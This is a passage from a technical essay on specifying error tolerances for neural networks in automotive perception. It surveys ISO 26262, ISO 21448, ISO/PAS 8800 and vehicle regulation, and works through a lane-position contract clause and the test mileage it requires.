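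Some partial specifications avoid the problem because they compare two outputs of the same network. If engineers shift a road image 50 pixels to the right, the predicted lane centre should also move 50 pixels to the right. They can test this on millions of unlabelled images. The test can't replace a tolerance, because a network that always places the lane centre 100 pixels too far to the right would still pass.

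Other partial specifications rule out implausible outputs. For example, an object at least 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian. A monitor could use this rule to reject some false detections while the car is driving.

Salay and Czarnecki wrote their proposal as a set of new requirements for ISO 26262. The ones that matter most for tolerance contracts are:

- Engineers use machine learning only if they can't acceptably program the function instead. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would qualify, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" would not, because sensors and conventional signal processing can do that.
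- They write the strongest partial specification they can, plus requirements for the training and test data.
- They analyse whether the training procedure is adequate, including how the loss function represents safety.
- They build the partial specification into training "to the extent possible".

The last two requirements link the loss to the contract, a link missing from the BSI stop-sign example. They are also too vague to enforce, because a supplier who made only a brief attempt to build the specification into training could claim to have done what was possible. Salay and Czarnecki described research on such training as in its infancy, and later experiments with logical losses on small images suggest that it has not advanced much since.

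Their report came out in August 2018 and was based on the 2011 edition. ISO published the current edition of the part on software, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), that December, probably too soon for the proposal to have affected it. ISO reviewed that edition in 2024 and confirmed it unchanged.

### What the newer ISO documents cover

A network that works as built but isn't accurate enough falls outside ISO 26262. According to ISO, the draft of Part 8 for the next edition excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. Tolerance contracts therefore depend more on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

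ISO 21448:2022 provides what ISO calls a general argument framework and guidance. It covers design, verification, validation and monitoring after sale, with separate clauses on evaluating the remaining risk and deciding whether to release the product. Machine learning is less prominent. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists a section called "Implications for Machine Learning" in the standard's Annex D, and ISO labels all four annexes "informative". In ISO's usage, an informative annex explains and advises but contains no requirements, so a supplier can ignore that section and still conform.

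Cheng wanted the tolerance loss to influence the revision of ISO 21448 then under way. The 2022 edition has a section on machine learning, but nothing in its scope or list of contents points to tolerances in the loss function. Cheng may have contributed to the discussion, but the plan to make contract-driven training part of the standard doesn't appear to have succeeded.

ISO/PAS 8800 is much closer to what a tolerance contract needs. The headings in ISO's list of contents match most parts of a contract:

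| Part of a contract | Heading in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Refinement of the input space definition |
| Guarantee | Restricting the occurrence of AI output insufficiencies |
| Tolerance and metric | Metrics, measurements and threshold design |
| Quality of the labels | Dataset safety analysis; dataset requirements development |
| Evidence | The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments |
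| Training loss | None in the clauses on requirements and development measures |

ISO/PAS 8800 may mention the loss function even though no heading does. The specification requires developers to justify their choice of AI methods, and an assessor could reasonably ask about the loss under that requirement. But ISO states that the document doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, and a rule that ties a loss function to a tolerance is such a detail. A supplier can probably follow the specification fully and train with mean squared error without explaining that choice.

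### The revisions under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It first planned to split the next version into two parts, each a publicly available specification (PAS), which is a preliminary kind of document. ISO now lists both parts as abandoned, most likely because the committee decided to develop the work as a full International Standard instead. On 3 March, ISO received a proposal for an International Standard on general requirements for AI safety. The project for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), a planned PAS on the same subject, ended 13 days later.

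ISO registered the general requirements as a project on 7 October, together with a first part on definitions, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026). Both are years from being usable if they take as long as ISO standards usually do. The general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and ISO leaves the details for machine learning to later parts, so a clause on tolerances and losses would belong in one of those.

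The two older standards are also changing. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026. The ballot on Part 8 of ISO 26262 runs until early January 2027. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the testing and certification company UL, gave 2027 as the expected date of the new edition and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it had to cover.

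Another project may matter more for tolerance contracts than any of these. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Chinese and American experts are jointly leading work on an international standard that would turn general principles of AI safety into measurable limits. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gave the example of at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, a limit that engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. The announcement includes no ISO number, so it is unclear whether the project is one of the later parts of the 8800 series.

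BMW's engineers found this division missing from ISO/PAS 8800. If three subsystems equally share a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours, each may fail once in 30,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 hours without a failure. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder than this arithmetic. In BMW's example, human drivers cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries in 10 million hours. One failure per 10,000 hours is about 670 times as frequent, so a car with that failure rate would match human drivers only if no more than about one failure in 670 severely injured or killed someone.

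### What the law requires

ISO standards are voluntary. A carmaker can make one binding on a supplier by writing it into the purchasing agreement, and a court may treat it as a measure of good practice after an accident, but carmakers don't need ISO's approval to sell a car. Governments set the legal requirements, several of which changed in 2026.

In June, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, governs the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object, it counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, and immediately enters into force in every country that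 hasn't opted out.

A car needs type approval before it can be sold in the European Union, and EU law already incorporates UN regulations of this kind into that approval, according to the European Commission (2025). The United States isn't a party to the agreement behind Regulation 185, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The country does take part in a parallel agreement on global technical regulations, but those regulations have no force there until the government makes them federal rules.

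GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel proposal for a global technical regulation. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, a safety case for the whole driving task, and monitoring after sale. The summary includes no numerical tolerance for any component. A tolerance contract could be a useful part of the safety case, but a manufacturer could also argue for safety without one.

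China will introduce a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 1 July 2027. The standard requires simulation, field and road tests, and safety assurance throughout the product's life, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

These rules all concern cars that drive themselves for at least part of a journey, so they do not cover the lane-centre network in an ordinary driver-assistance system, where a person has to keep watching the road. The law is beginning to require an argument that the vehicle is safe, but the carmaker still decides what requirements a learned component must meet.

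### Where engineers get stuck

Engineers who build perception systems have trouble specifying much of what a contract must contain. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people at five companies. The interviewees found it difficult to specify requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and the operational design domain (ODD) instead. They also struggled to break vehicle requirements down into requirements for the vehicle's parts, specify data and annotations, and quantify quality.

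The interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, so some of this may have improved. But as the published applications of ISO/PAS 8800 showed, requiring engineers to derive a threshold doesn't give them one. A worked example of a clause would probably help them more than another general principle.

### A clause for a lane-position network

This example uses the network from the earlier lane-keeping calculation, for a car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The tolerance of 0.4 metres comes from that calculation, and the other numbers are illustrative.

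| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Sideways distance from the lane centre to the middle of the car when the camera takes the image, in metres, positive to the right |
| Shape of the tolerance | Within 0.4 m of the true value, equally in both directions; a missing value counts as a violation |
| Origin of the tolerance | Car and lane widths as above; the controller corrects a quarter of the measured offset per step; wind and road slope push the car by at most 0.1 m per step |
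| Assumed conditions | Motorway, lane at least 3.5 m wide, markings present on both sides, visibility above 200 m, camera self-test passed |
| Violation rate | At most 1 in 10,000 one-kilometre stretches contains a violation, separately for dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights |
| Confidence | 95% that all four limits hold |
| Label uncertainty | The reference position is accurate to 0.05 m, except in at most 1 in 20,000 stretches |
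| Metric | Share of stretches in which the network ever differs from the reference by more than 0.35 m |
| Loss | The supplier's choice, with a written justification and results from at least five training runs |
| Retraining | Any change to the network, camera or controller ends the guarantee until the supplier has repeated the affected tests |

The clause counts stretches of road instead of images because a network that misreads a worn marking will usually misread it in many images in a row. Neighbouring stretches can also share a worn marking or low sun, so the test should draw stretches from many roads and drives.

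Someone other than the supplier has to be able to check the assumed conditions without using the network. "Markings present on both sides" is a usable condition if a road survey can establish whether it holds. If the clause required markings "clearly visible to the camera", the supplier could argue after every failure that the markings hadn't been clearly visible.

At 100 km/h, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 kilometres means one violation per 100 hours of driving in each condition. A violation does not necessarily cause an accident. If the network is wrong by 1 metre for a single step, the controller moves the car by 25 centimetres, which is harmless when the car starts from the middle of the lane. To meet a limit like Li's of one failure per 10,000 hours, the carmaker would have to show that at most one violation in 100 makes the car leave its lane. This figure assumes that nothing else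 in the car ever fails.

The test uses 0.35 metres, although the contract allows 0.4, because the labels are uncertain. If the network is more than 0.4 metres from the truth, either it is more than 0.35 metres from the reference or the reference is off by more than 0.05 metres. The true violation rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates of these two errors. The clause divides the allowed rate equally between them, so the network may be more than 0.35 metres from the reference in at most 1 in 20,000 stretches.

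Each of these refinements makes the test longer. The table shows how many stretches the supplier has to drive without a violation.

| What the supplier has to show | Stretches without a violation |
|---|---|
| A rate of 1 in 10,000 over all conditions together, with 95% confidence | 30,000 |
| The same in each of the four conditions | 120,000 |
| 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once | 175,000 |
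| Half of the allowed rate set aside for errors in the reference | 350,000 |

The third row is larger than the second because the chances of passing a bad network by luck can add up over the four tests, as the error rates did for the four sides of a box. Each test must therefore have at most a 1.25% chance of passing a bad network.

In total, the supplier needs 350,000 kilometres of evaluated driving, and has to drive further than that if it evaluates only some stretches of each drive. This is expensive, mainly because the test cars need precise positioning, but a large supplier could do it. A rate of 1 in 10 million would take 350 million kilometres, which isn't feasible even for a large supplier.

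### The link between loss and guarantee

The clause lets the supplier choose the loss but requires a reason for the choice. The supplier could cite the bound that comes from training with a smaller Δ than the contract's, as with the lane-centre network. With a training Δ of 0.2 metres, an average loss of 0.0001 on a set of test images means that at most 0.44% of them can be over the 0.35-metre limit. This bound is far too weak to prove a rate of 1 in 20,000, but it shows that the supplier is reducing something related to the guarantee.

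An experiment is probably more convincing. The supplier trains at least five networks and checks whether those with a lower loss also err by more than 0.35 metres less often on data kept out of training. If they don't, the supplier should expect that reducing the loss further won't lower the violation rate. The same comparison would show whether a composite score, such as the stop-sign detector's, belongs in the contract.

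### Retraining and repeated attempts

Suppliers retrain networks often, and driving 350,000 new kilometres each time isn't realistic. They can instead run the new network on stored recordings not used for training, as at BMW. If the controller changes, the carmaker first has to recalculate the tolerance. Engineers can then compare the network's existing outputs on those recordings with the new tolerance.

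Because recordings can be reused, suppliers may be tempted to keep testing networks until one passes. At 95% confidence, a network right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier tests ten such networks on the recordings, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. The standard should therefore require suppliers to log every attempt, including the failed ones. A supplier who wants ten attempts can allow each a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, but each network then needs about 77% more stretches without a violation to pass.

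An independent test house could hold the recordings and report only pass or fail, which would stop engineers from looking at the failures and adjusting the network to them. But the failures are the most useful part of the data, and the supplier will eventually want to train on them. The test house would then have to replace those recordings with new ones.

### Checking the contract before anyone uses it

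A clause can look precise and still be useless. Work from 2026 on kernel contracts includes a simple check for this. Each contract must have at least one example that conforms to it and one that violates it but still passes basic tests.

The lane-position clause passes because it requires something that the basic test of average error doesn't. A network that is always 10 centimetres off conforms to the clause, but one that is nearly perfect on most roads violates it if, once every 1,000 kilometres, it mistakes a tar seam for a marking and is then wrong by a metre. The second network would do very well on any test of average error.

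Other clauses fail one half of the check or the other. If the carmaker halves the strength of the steering corrections, the calculated tolerance falls to zero, and no real network can conform. A clause that only requires an output between −2 and +2 metres fails the other half, because a simple range check already enforces it and any network that passes the basic test also conforms. Trying to write down a violating example would probably have exposed the problem with the BSI wording that literally allowed false stop signs in 98% of frames, because a detector that reports false signs in half of all frames conforms to it.

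This takes almost no resources and doesn't need a trained network, so a carmaker can do it before asking suppliers for offers. It can't show that the tolerance is the right one.

### Whether to prescribe a loss

A standard could go further and require a particular kind of loss, such as one that contains Δ. There is a respectable case for this, since ISO 26262 already prescribes methods and recommends them more strongly for functions that carry more risk. Salay and Czarnecki describe its underlying principle as developing with enough rigour to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, without explicitly measuring an error rate. The same reasoning could apply to networks whose allowed failure rate is too low to test. The loss also shapes the network's behaviour everywhere, including on roads nobody recorded, while a test covers only the roads in its sample.

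The evidence for any particular training loss is too weak for a standard to require it. The tolerance loss has still not been tested directly, and it probably does worse than an ordinary loss when the labels are accurate. Requiring it could therefore make some networks less safe, and the rule would be slow to change, since the current edition of ISO 26262's software part has been in force for eight years. An assessor would also find it hard to confirm which loss a supplier had used over months of training, but could easily repeat a count of violations.

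If a standard prescribes only evidence, a supplier could train on anything, submit networks until one passes and have no idea why it did. The log of attempts limits this, as does the written justification of the loss function, in which the supplier must explain how training relates to the guarantee. Neither is enough for very low failure rates, where the carmaker needs redundant sensors or an independent monitor, whatever the loss function.

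So the standard should require the evidence and justification, and leave the formula to the supplier. If one loss proves reliably better in the direct comparison suggested for the lane-centre network, the committee could recommend that loss in the standard, as ISO 26262 does with other techniques.
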